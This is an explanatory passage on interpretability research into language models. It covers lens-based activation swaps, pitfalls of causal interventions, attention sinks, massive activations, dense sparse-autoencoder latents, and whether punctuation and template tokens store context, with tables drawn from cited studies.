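J-lens swaps often worked for countries and products but almost never for ordinary words. Swapping the words' logit-lens directions did little better, with success rates of 6% for antonyms and 7% for translation even at the best layer. Copying the whole state usually worked, so the state contained the word in a form the rest of the model could use, but neither lens gave a direction that could change it. The successful swaps moved the state by only 1% to 5% of its length, so a small edit can be enough if it has the right direction.

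The copies are also evidence of where the tags come from. At layer 12, Zahedi and colleagues looked at which tokens' J-lens scores rose most after a copy. The new country was among the top five in 65% of cases, but the new word ranked only about 1,100th in the antonym task and 2,100th in the translation task, below formatting tokens. Comparing scores before and after a copy should cancel most of what the two states share, so a constant offset, like the 6 in the toy state, is unlikely to fully explain why formatting tokens rank so highly here. Some of their score probably depends on the word, or on how the J-lens treats differences between words. This result covers only 20 pairs per task.

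Every swap in these tasks stopped working after layer 21 or 22. For example, when the researchers replaced the state at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan, the answer changed from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" up to layer 21 but stayed "Moscow" from layer 22 on. By then, the positions after the country had already received information about it, which Zahedi and colleagues call the handoff.

"Undue" became readable just early enough for a swap to change the answer. Swapping it for "rural" had no effect at layer 12, where both words still decoded to formatting tokens. A swap with s = 4 changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. Of 100 antonym pairs, this was the only one for which a J-lens swap succeeded.

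"Comfortable", by contrast, became readable only after the handoff. Swapping it for "unfold" never produced "fold", and the model kept answering "uncomfortable".

Across 100 pairs, the worse the J-lens ranked the old word at its own position, the less the change from the swap resembled the change from copying (rank correlation −0.62). This fits the researchers' explanation that the J-lens's averaging works poorly for words with many senses. If so, a tag at the top of the list is partly a sign of what the lens has missed.

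Zahedi and colleagues also found a word that was readable at two positions in a prompt but apparently used at only one. In the Dallas prompt, the J-lens shows "Texas" at the position of "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the final "is". When they swapped the state for another at the city's position, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. When they made the swap at the final position, it did so in at most 8%, and in the Dallas example it answered "California" instead of "Sacramento".

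These experiments cover one model and one prompt format per task, with 25 to 100 items in each condition. They include only single-token words and questions that the model answered correctly. In a small pilot with Gemma-3-1B, J-lens swaps again worked better than logit-lens swaps, but the pilot tested only countries and capitals. It is unknown how often a markup readout hides a usable word in larger models or in ordinary text.

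### Testing the tag itself

Neither kind of edit isolates the markup direction. Copying replaced the whole state, including any component along the tag's direction, and the swaps changed the directions of ordinary words. The experiments therefore show that states that decode to markup also contain other content, but not whether the markup direction itself has an effect. No published study appears to have removed a formatting token's direction from early states that decode to it and compared the result with a size-matched control.

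The experiment would be quick, since the MicroLens viewer reruns Gemma-3-4B-it in 4 to 6 seconds on a laptop after an edit. A researcher could remove the closing-tag direction from the state of "comfortable" at layer 12, well before the handoff, and check whether the model still answers "uncomfortable". Closing tags for bold text and headings may have similar directions, so it would make sense to remove them together. Otherwise, removing one tag's direction might just move the other tag to the top of the list.

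Comparing zero and mean ablation would help to interpret the result:

| Zeroing the tag's component | Replacing it with its average | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No more effect than the random control | No more effect than the random control | The direction carries no detectable load in this task |
| More effect | No more effect | The model needs the component as a constant |
| More effect | More effect | The model uses the way the component varies between inputs |

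An antonym task alone isn't enough to determine whether the model uses the direction. If the direction represents the possibility that a closing tag comes next, removing it should affect predictions on web pages but may not affect antonyms. The test should therefore include prompts in which "comfortable" stands inside a bold tag, and measure how much removing the direction lowers the probability of the closing tag. If removal had an effect there but none on antonyms, that would mean the model uses the direction only when it processes markup.

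### How interventions can mislead

A small effect can mean other components have compensated for the removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads help write the correct name, which normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing all three lowers the lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

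This compensation depended on which heads were missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the original three. When they removed these sets instead, their method no longer identified the backups. In another test, they removed the original three heads while holding the identified backups at their normal outputs, which sharply reduced the lead. Similarly, if removing a tag direction has little effect, the experimenter can repeat the removal while holding later components at their original values to check whether they were compensating.

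Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when something is missing. They varied the strength of a signal that helps four models judge statements as true or false, and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Most of them already opposed the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. The researchers selected these directions because their output vectors favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for components in general. On either account, the effect of removing a part can understate what it normally does.

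Patching along a single direction can also create an effect that never occurs in the intact model. Suppose the first entry of a state differs between prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second entry is 0 on every real input, but any other value would change the answer. The source state is (4, 0) and the target state is (0, 0). Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 turns the target into (2, 2). The answer changes because the second entry is no longer 0. This makes the diagonal appear to carry the answer, even though the only entry that varies on real inputs has no effect.

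Makelov and colleagues constructed a case of this kind in 2023, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are. To measure the risk, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and activated only in unusual states. They then used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction along which patching produces a desired answer. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful patches relied mainly on the easier-to-detect kinds of planted pathway.

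In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches showed signs of relying on abnormal activity in individual units. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, which patched the final position in a grammar task and excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. Removing the fixed direction of an HTML tag should carry less of this risk than a learned search, because no one has optimised that direction to change the answer.

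An edit can produce an abnormal state even when every number in it is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose all normal states lie within 1 unit of the centre. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 units from the centre. The researchers found that three common kinds of intervention moved real models' states away from their usual distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, but it can mislead researchers if that part triggers computations that normal inputs don't.

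Checking how far an edited state lies from normal ones may not be enough. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patched states whose Mahalanobis distance from the average exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much the states normally vary in each direction. Without further scaling, the threshold would flag almost every state in a large model, because even normal states with 2,560 entries are typically about 50 from the average, the square root of 2,560.

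Liu and Chen found that Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results across their models and tasks. Two other distance measures did worse than chance at identifying misleading successes in the "he" or "she" task, where the misleading edits tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine ones. Rerunning the edited model while keeping later feed-forward units within their normal ranges was a more reliable check. If the effect disappeared, it had probably depended on abnormal activity. This worked well when individual units left their normal ranges, but much less well when only their combination was unusual.

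Chat and prompt templates complicate patching in practice because copying activations by position number only works if the two prompts line up. Li and Janson note that replacing activations with those from a matched prompt relies heavily on the prompts having the same tokens at all but a few positions. Zahedi and colleagues met this condition by using single-token words and changing only one of them. A prompt made up of "Q:", a name, a line break and "A:" may not meet it. If the name is "France", which takes one token, the line break is the fourth token. If the name is "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the fourth token is the second piece of the name and the line break is the seventh.

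Copying the fourth state from the second prompt into the first would put part of "Colosseum" where the line break should be. If the answer changed, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that line breaks store the subject of a question. A longer system message or an extra template marker could cause the same error. Mean ablation has the same problem, because averaging the fourth position over prompts of different lengths mixes line breaks with pieces of words. Matching tokens by their role in the template, such as "the line break after the name", avoids this. The matched states may still differ because their tokens are at different positions, so prompts of equal length are safer where the task allows them.

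## Are attention sinks and always-active features needed for the output?

Researchers have compared setting features to zero with setting them to their average value for some features that seem to carry as little meaning as an HTML tag. One example is the extreme values that many models have at the first token of a text, or at a full stop or newline, where attention heads direct much of their attention. Another is features that are active on a large share of all tokens but have no obvious meaning.

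### Why attention collects on one token

An attention head's output at position i is a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each position up to and including i:

o_i = A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_ii v_i

An attention head's weights come from a softmax, so they add up to one. A head that matches closing brackets with opening ones has nothing useful to add in a sentence without brackets, but its weights can't all be zero. If it spread them evenly, it would add a mixture of information from irrelevant words to the state. It can avoid this by putting almost all the weight on a token with a very small value vector, which is then called an attention sink.

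Suppose the sink's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 10. With 95% of the weight on the sink, the output is at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.6 long, so the head adds very little. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that the value has to be small if a head is to stay silent in this way. If a share of at least 1 − ε of the attention goes to the sink, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V_max, then the length of the sink's value v_s satisfies:

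‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.5 and V_max = 10, the limit is about 1.05.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports measurements from a model that controls robots using images and text. In layer 1, the beginning-of-text marker received 78% of the attention, but its value vector had a length of 0.73. The other text tokens received 11% of the attention, and their value vectors had a median length of 6.19. Multiplying attention by length gives 0.57 for the marker and 0.69 for the other text tokens, so an attention map of this layer would greatly exaggerate the marker's contribution.

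*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax model to have a sink. In the task it studies, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. In experiments, a model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, solved the task without a sink.

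Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks also stop information from different tokens mixing too much as it passes through many layers. This fits the idea that sinks are a harmless target for attention, since a head that adds nothing can't mix information between tokens.

Attention heads can depend on having a sink as a target even when its value vector contributes almost nothing. Fesser and colleagues tested sinks in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. Some sinks, called "no-op" sinks, had value vectors close to zero, and setting these to exactly zero barely changed the model's final states. Giving the sink an ordinary token's value, or blocking attention to it, changed them much more.

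Other sinks, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcast sinks, had value vectors of normal length and added much the same vector at every position. Zeroing their values had a large effect, but replacing them with the average or with the value from another image had a much smaller one, so most of what these sinks add seems to be a constant. The study covers only image models, so it doesn't show how common each kind of sink is in language models.

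Even when a model needs a sink, it may not matter which token serves as one. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed sinks on image tokens from models that process images and text. In the models with full attention, the attention went back to the text sink, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

### Massive activations

At many sink tokens, a few entries of the state vector are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these entries massive activations and defines them as those whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, only two of the 4,096 entries are ever massive, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. These massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay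 almost constant until layer 30.

The location of massive activations varies between models. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". The location can also depend on whether the prompt includes a beginning-of-text marker. In an example from the paper *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop, but they move to the marker if it is included.

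To test whether the models need these values, Sun and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear. They either set them to zero or set them to their average over 100 texts. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 | Accuracy |
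|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B reduced its accuracy to roughly chance, but replacing them with fixed averages had almost no effect. The averages came from a different text collection, so the constants aren't specific to the test data. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations also did no damage, but this is much weaker evidence than the comparison with averages because it changes the hidden state far less. The two models tested need massive activations as constants, and the small variation around the average doesn't matter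 for these tests.

Normalisation may explain why zeroing does so much damage. Entries of about 2,557 and −1,507 make the root-mean-square size of the state at least 46. Normalisation divides by this size, which turns those two entries into about 55 and −32 and an ordinary entry of 0.2 into 0.004, so the next layer receives almost the same vector whatever the token is. Zeroing the two large entries shrinks the divisor and returns the ordinary entries to their usual size, so heads that normally receive a sink at this position receive an ordinary token instead.

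This could also produce attractor tokens. A logit lens applies the same kind of normalisation before scoring, so at positions with massive activations it should give nearly the same list of tokens for every text. The effect would be limited to the first token, delimiters and a few function words, and therefore wouldn't explain why "comfortable" decoded to a closing tag in Gemma.

### How the extreme values form

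Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the process in seven Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, these maps turn the token's state towards one direction, s. The states of full stops and newlines can also turn towards s, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves there.

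One or two early feed-forward blocks then act as an amplifier. For a few entries, the value they add is approximately:

added value ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here h is the normalised state and λ is a very large number. The component along s is squared, so a component ten times as large produces a value a hundred times as large. Most tokens have almost no component in this direction, so the effect on them is negligible. When the researchers put each vocabulary item at the start of a text, more than 98% produced massive activations in every model. The exceptions were mainly characters from rare scripts whose input vectors had hardly changed during training.

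Near the end of the network, a few blocks roughly cancel the earlier values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This is like the −6 in the toy example of lens errors, where later layers cancelled a constant that the logit lens still counted.

In a trained model, these values can cause the sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first layer's feed-forward contribution at the beginning-of-text marker in LLaMA3 8B prevented attention sinks from forming at any depth.

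### Models without sinks

A model may depend on massive activations only because its design lacks a better alternative. In the 2024 study, Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, which gave the heads something other than a word to attend to. This model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a larger scale by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread sinks are among the heads:

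| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
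| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so it can switch the head off even when the head's attention isn't on a sink. Sinks almost disappeared when the gate depended on the current state, but not when it was fixed. This supports the explanation that sinks let a head switch off for some inputs.

Sinks and massive activations also did not always change together. Extra normalisation reduced the largest activation by more than 80% but left the sinks in place. DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately instead of dividing by the size of the whole vector, made sinks more common. Training only on later positions made sinks less common and activations ten times as large. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words, which matters less when a model never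 learns from short contexts.

Other papers also found that sinks don't require massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) produced stronger sinks with much smaller states by changing which tokens can attend to which. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), gating only the value vectors reduced massive activations but left some of the sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) proposes why gating the attention output shrinks both sinks and massive activations. During training, error signals from many later positions pass back through the same sink token's value vector, and their combined effect may make the token's activations grow. The gate weakens each signal.

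Instead of gating, one can add an extra entry to the softmax that isn't attached to any token. In models with 124 million parameters, *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that this reduced the attention on the first position from 6.0% to 0.5%. The length of the value vector at that position rose from 0.42 to 0.99 relative to those at later positions. It no longer had to be small because heads had stopped using the first token as a target.

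It is less clear whether removing extreme values harms a model. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion parameters and found that DynamicTanh raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216. It had done no harm in the 7-billion-parameter experiment. Learning rates may explain part of the difference. The 2-billion-parameter DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at a learning rate of 0.0005, far below that study's usual 0.0043, while the 7-billion-parameter study used 0.0003 for its baseline.

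Capping the activations during training was also harmful. Training failed with a cap of 100 or lower, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. In a model with gated attention, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Adding a gate after each normalisation lowered the loss, and in a model with about 25 billion parameters it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. So models seem to need the function that extreme values perform, and they do at least as well when a gate performs it directly.

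Several recent models already use such designs. According to Qiu and colleagues, GPT-OSS, which uses learned sinks, has no massive activations at real tokens, and the largest activation in Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, is only 38.5. Both models still have entries that are unusually large at almost every token, which the researchers call residual sinks.

A residual sink can matter without contributing much itself. In one of their models, entry 304 was always large, but the learned gain that follows normalisation multiplied it by as little as 0.004. The entry mainly increased the divisor for all the other entries, as the 6 does in the toy state (6, 2). After normalisation and a gain of 0.004, that 6 would be only about 0.005. A researcher using a probe or lens that measures only what the entry adds would conclude that it does nothing.

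Removing one kind of sink can also make another more common. When Fesser and colleagues added gating to a vision transformer, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A model without sinks at the first token may therefore still have constant features elsewhere.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's states as sums of a few learned features, called latents:

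f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the state, f contains the strengths of the latents, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few active latents, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Ideally, each latent responds to something specific, such as mentions of a bridge, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers often can't tell what they respond to. These dense latents are a clear case of placeholder features.

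One view is that dense latents are by-products of training the SAE and so should be penalised away. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) proposed a method for doing this. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) is the main paper for the opposing view. It studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B.

Their main test was to train an SAE on the model's layer 25 states, remove the directions of its dense latents from those states, and train a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result held for two SAE sizes, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. The dense latents must therefore depend on something in the model's states. But the control matched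 only the number of directions removed, not how much of the states they account for, and the test can't show that each latent corresponds to one meaningful property.

Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. One would expect such pairs for a property that every token has to some degree, such as its position in a sentence.

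Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track or do | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Early layers for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the whole text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions that hardly affect any token's score directly | Last layers |
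| Alphabet | Raise or lower the scores of words with the same first letter | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction in which the states vary most | Various layers |

The paragraph latents normally vary with the distance from the last newline, but in the paper's example they did not respond to newlines that the researchers had inserted. So a feature that looks like a newline counter may actually represent where a paragraph begins.

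The nullspace latents are the best evidence that a feature can decode to meaningless tokens and still affect the output. These latents made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, and they typically promoted under-trained tokens when decoded. The researchers replaced the state's component along each latent's direction with a fixed value, then did the same for 50 randomly chosen latents. For some nullspace latents, this changed the output's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens, much more than it did for the random ones. Removing the most influential pair made the model's predictions more certain.

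The final normalisation explains most of this effect. A component in the nullspace adds nothing to any token's score, but it makes the state longer, which increases the normalisation's divisor and shrinks all the scores together. Suppose the choice is between two tokens whose scores are 2 points apart, which gives the leading one a probability of 88%. Doubling the divisor leaves them 1 point apart, and the probability falls to 73%. When Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen, entropy changed much less. The pair's activity also correlated strongly with the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Other latents in this class had negligible effects.

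To test the context-binding latents, the researchers added one direction from a pair while Gemma wrote a continuation. A pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Adding a direction often moved the continuation towards the topic it had tracked in that text. For the 11 most successful pairs, a language model judge couldn't classify 2% to 5% of continuations when given examples from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. This suggests that the meaning of these latents depends on context. But the added vector was twice its usual strength, so although the directions can influence the topic, the experiment doesn't show that the model needs them.

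Dense latents may still be artefacts in some cases. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The latents may also divide a set of meaningful directions arbitrarily, because an SAE gains little from separating features that are nearly always active together. Penalising dense latents could therefore make an SAE easier to read while hiding information the model represents on most tokens.

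### Idle, constant or informative

The interventions support a different verdict for each feature:

| Feature | Set to zero | Replaced by a constant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector of a no-op sink, in image models | Little change | Little change | Idle, but heads need the sink as a target |
| Value vector of a broadcast sink, in image models | Large change | Much smaller change | Needed mostly as a constant |
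| Massive activations in LLaMA2 | Accuracy falls to chance | Almost no change | Needed as a constant |
| Strongest nullspace latents | No test | Output entropy changes | Informative about uncertainty, and used |
| Context-binding latents | No test | No test | Informative, and able to influence the topic |
| Position, alphabet and meaningful-word latents | No test | No test | Informative, but use unknown |
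| Principal-component latents | No test | No test | Unknown |

The position latents would be the easiest of the untested classes to check. A researcher could replace the component along a sentence-position direction with its value from the end of another sentence, and measure whether Gemma gives a full stop too much probability in the middle of a clause. Replacing the component with its average over all positions would show how much accuracy the model loses without information about sentence position. Changes of the same size along random directions would be the control for both edits.

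## Do punctuation, newlines and template tokens store content?

A full stop, newline or chat marker could store a summary of the text before it for later tokens to use. But a full stop that acts as an attention sink may add almost nothing to the positions that attend to it.

### How a delimiter could collect a clause

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "Dave" in "Dave is nice." can't include "nice". The full stop is a convenient place to store the whole statement because it comes after every word and has little meaning of its own to represent. The same is true of a newline after a line of verse, and of the template tokens after a user's message, which are the first positions where the model has the complete request.

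Suppose an attention head has the value vector (4, 0) at "Dave" and (0, 4) at "nice". If the head puts half its attention on each word when it attends from the full stop, it adds (2, 2) to the state there. When the question "Is Dave nice?" appears later in the prompt, another head can attend to the full stop and copy both pieces of information in one step.

The model may not use a statement stored at the full stop, since tokens in the question can attend to "Dave" and "nice" directly. Recovering the statement from the full stop's state would therefore show only that the state holds it. Heavy attention to the full stop wouldn't prove storage either, because it could be a sink that adds nothing, or adds the same vector regardless of the clause. A better test is to replace its state with the one from the full stop of "Ben is purple." and check whether the model now answers as if that had been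 the statement.

### Recovering the earlier text

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined that token's states from all layers into one vector, e_i, and gave it to a trainable copy of the same model. The copy learned to reconstruct the text before the token. Their score is the reconstruction loss:

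C_i = −log P(w_1, …, w_(i−1) | e_i)

A lower score means the copy assigns a higher probability to the true earlier text. On random passages from Wikipedia, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores, and nouns had some of the highest. This held for models of several sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

The method probably overstates how much information the states hold, because its decoder is a full language model that can turn a vague hint about the topic into a good guess at the text. A simple probe can't do this. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder's design and training data may affect the scores.

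To see whether these tokens matter for performance, they deleted them from the prompts of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, while BABILong-4k scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. In one condition, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords (common function words) and punctuation that it judged unnecessary for the meaning. The table shows accuracy in percent:

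| Model | Benchmark | Full text | No articles | No punctuation | No stopwords | GPT-4o's removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 39.8 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 42.3 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 43.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BABILong-4k | 42.0 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 38.7 |
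| Mistral-7B | BABILong-4k | 37.3 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | BABILong-4k | 38.8 | 38.9 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BABILong-4k | 36.6 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 30.8 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that models store important context in these tokens. But deleting a token removes its text as well as its state. A question may lose part of its meaning without "in" and "on", and text without punctuation is unlike most of the models' training data.

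The pattern of performance drops also fits the storage explanation poorly. Determiners had some of the lowest reconstruction losses, yet removing articles lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points and didn't lower Llama-3-8B's score on BABILong-4k. Removing all stopwords, many of which carry grammatical meaning, did far more damage. On BABILong-4k, GPT-4o's selective removals hurt Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly more than deleting every stopword and punctuation mark (31.4% and 32.2%). A careful selection shouldn't do more damage than deleting them all, so noise or mistakes in GPT-4o's editing may account for some of the drop.

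### Swapping the states at full stops

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) changed the models' internal states and left the text unchanged. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions about facts and rules. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers were true, false and unknown, and the models answered 93% to 96% of the questions correctly.

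One test set the states at all full stops and question marks to zero in a single layer. Punctuation counted as necessary in that layer if accuracy collapsed. The reverse test zeroed the states at all the other tokens, and punctuation counted as sufficient if accuracy stayed high. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

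The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks. The question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers, but in the example prompt it is also the last token, where a language model normally produces its answer. If the other prompts end the same way, late layers would depend on that position whatever token was there. Zeroing can also do damage just by creating an abnormal state, as it does with massive activations.

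A second experiment avoids both problems. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with the one from another prompt, and asked about the other prompt's first fact. For example, they gave the full stop after "Dave is nice" the state from the full stop after "Ben is purple", and asked "Is Ben purple?" DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the other prompt a little over 20% of the time when the swap was made in most layers, but about 60% of the time when it was made in layer 4. GPT-2's success rate also peaked in layer 4. The swap had little effect on Gemma in any layer.

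The timing supports the idea that the sentence's content moves to the full stop. When the researchers swapped the words of the first sentence but left its full stop unchanged, the success rate started high and had dropped sharply by layer 4 in both GPT-2 and DeepSeek. The full stop's effect faded after that layer, presumably because its content had already been copied to later tokens. If so, the full stop stores the content only temporarily.

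### Template words in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples that share a template, such as "Article:" before a news item and "Answer:" before its category. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested which tokens in the examples a model uses to classify a new item. Most of the models tested are now old, although a later version adds Gemma 3 4B.

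They divided the examples into template tokens, stopwords (including punctuation) and content words. The model first processed all four examples normally. The researchers then restricted which of the resulting states the new item could attend to, but always left the instruction and the example labels visible. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over six classification datasets:

| Model | No examples | Content words only | Stopwords only | Template tokens only | All tokens |
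|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 19.5 | 34.3 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0 | 37.9 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3 | 39.2 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 33B | 54.6 | 47.9 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

Every model came within about 3.5 points of its normal accuracy when only the template tokens were visible. The content words helped much less, although they are far more numerous, and three models were less accurate with only the content words visible than with no examples at all.

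On a news dataset with four categories, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9% with only content words visible. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must usually have produced something other than a valid category. Some of its failure therefore has nothing to do with stored content. The model may mostly use the template states to determine what kind of answer to give and where.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the template states also contain information from the content words by comparing masking those words with deleting them. The new item can attend to the same template tokens and stopwords in both cases. The states of these tokens can contain information from the content words only with masking, because the model then computes the states while the content words are still in the prompt.

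| Model | Accuracy with content words masked | Accuracy with content words deleted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 57.1 | 44.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 7B | 72.8 | 54.9 | 17.9 |
| Llama 13B | 70.6 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 33B | 80.1 | 70.4 | 9.7 |

The differences are good evidence that template tokens and stopwords collect content that the model later uses, although deletion may also affect the scores by making the examples look strange. They also put a rough limit on the size of this effect. Llama 33B scored 54.6% without examples, so about 16 of its 25.5 points of improvement remained even when the examples had no content words.

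Deleting the template tokens reduced accuracy to 0% for every model and task, but adding back only the last one, at the end of the prompt, restored performance. Without it, the models had no cue to produce a label. A deletion test alone would have made the template tokens in the examples appear to store much more than they do, and the LLM-Microscope benchmarks may have a milder version of this problem.

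The template's wording mattered more for the smaller model. When Bai and colleagues replaced "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings and repeated the same strings in every example, Llama 33B's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2%, and Llama 7B's from 74.8% to 15.5%. Using different random strings in each example lowered accuracy further, to 64.2% and 11.6%. Evidently, the larger model could use almost any recurring string as a delimiter, while the smaller one needed meaningful words.

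### Rhymes at the end of a line

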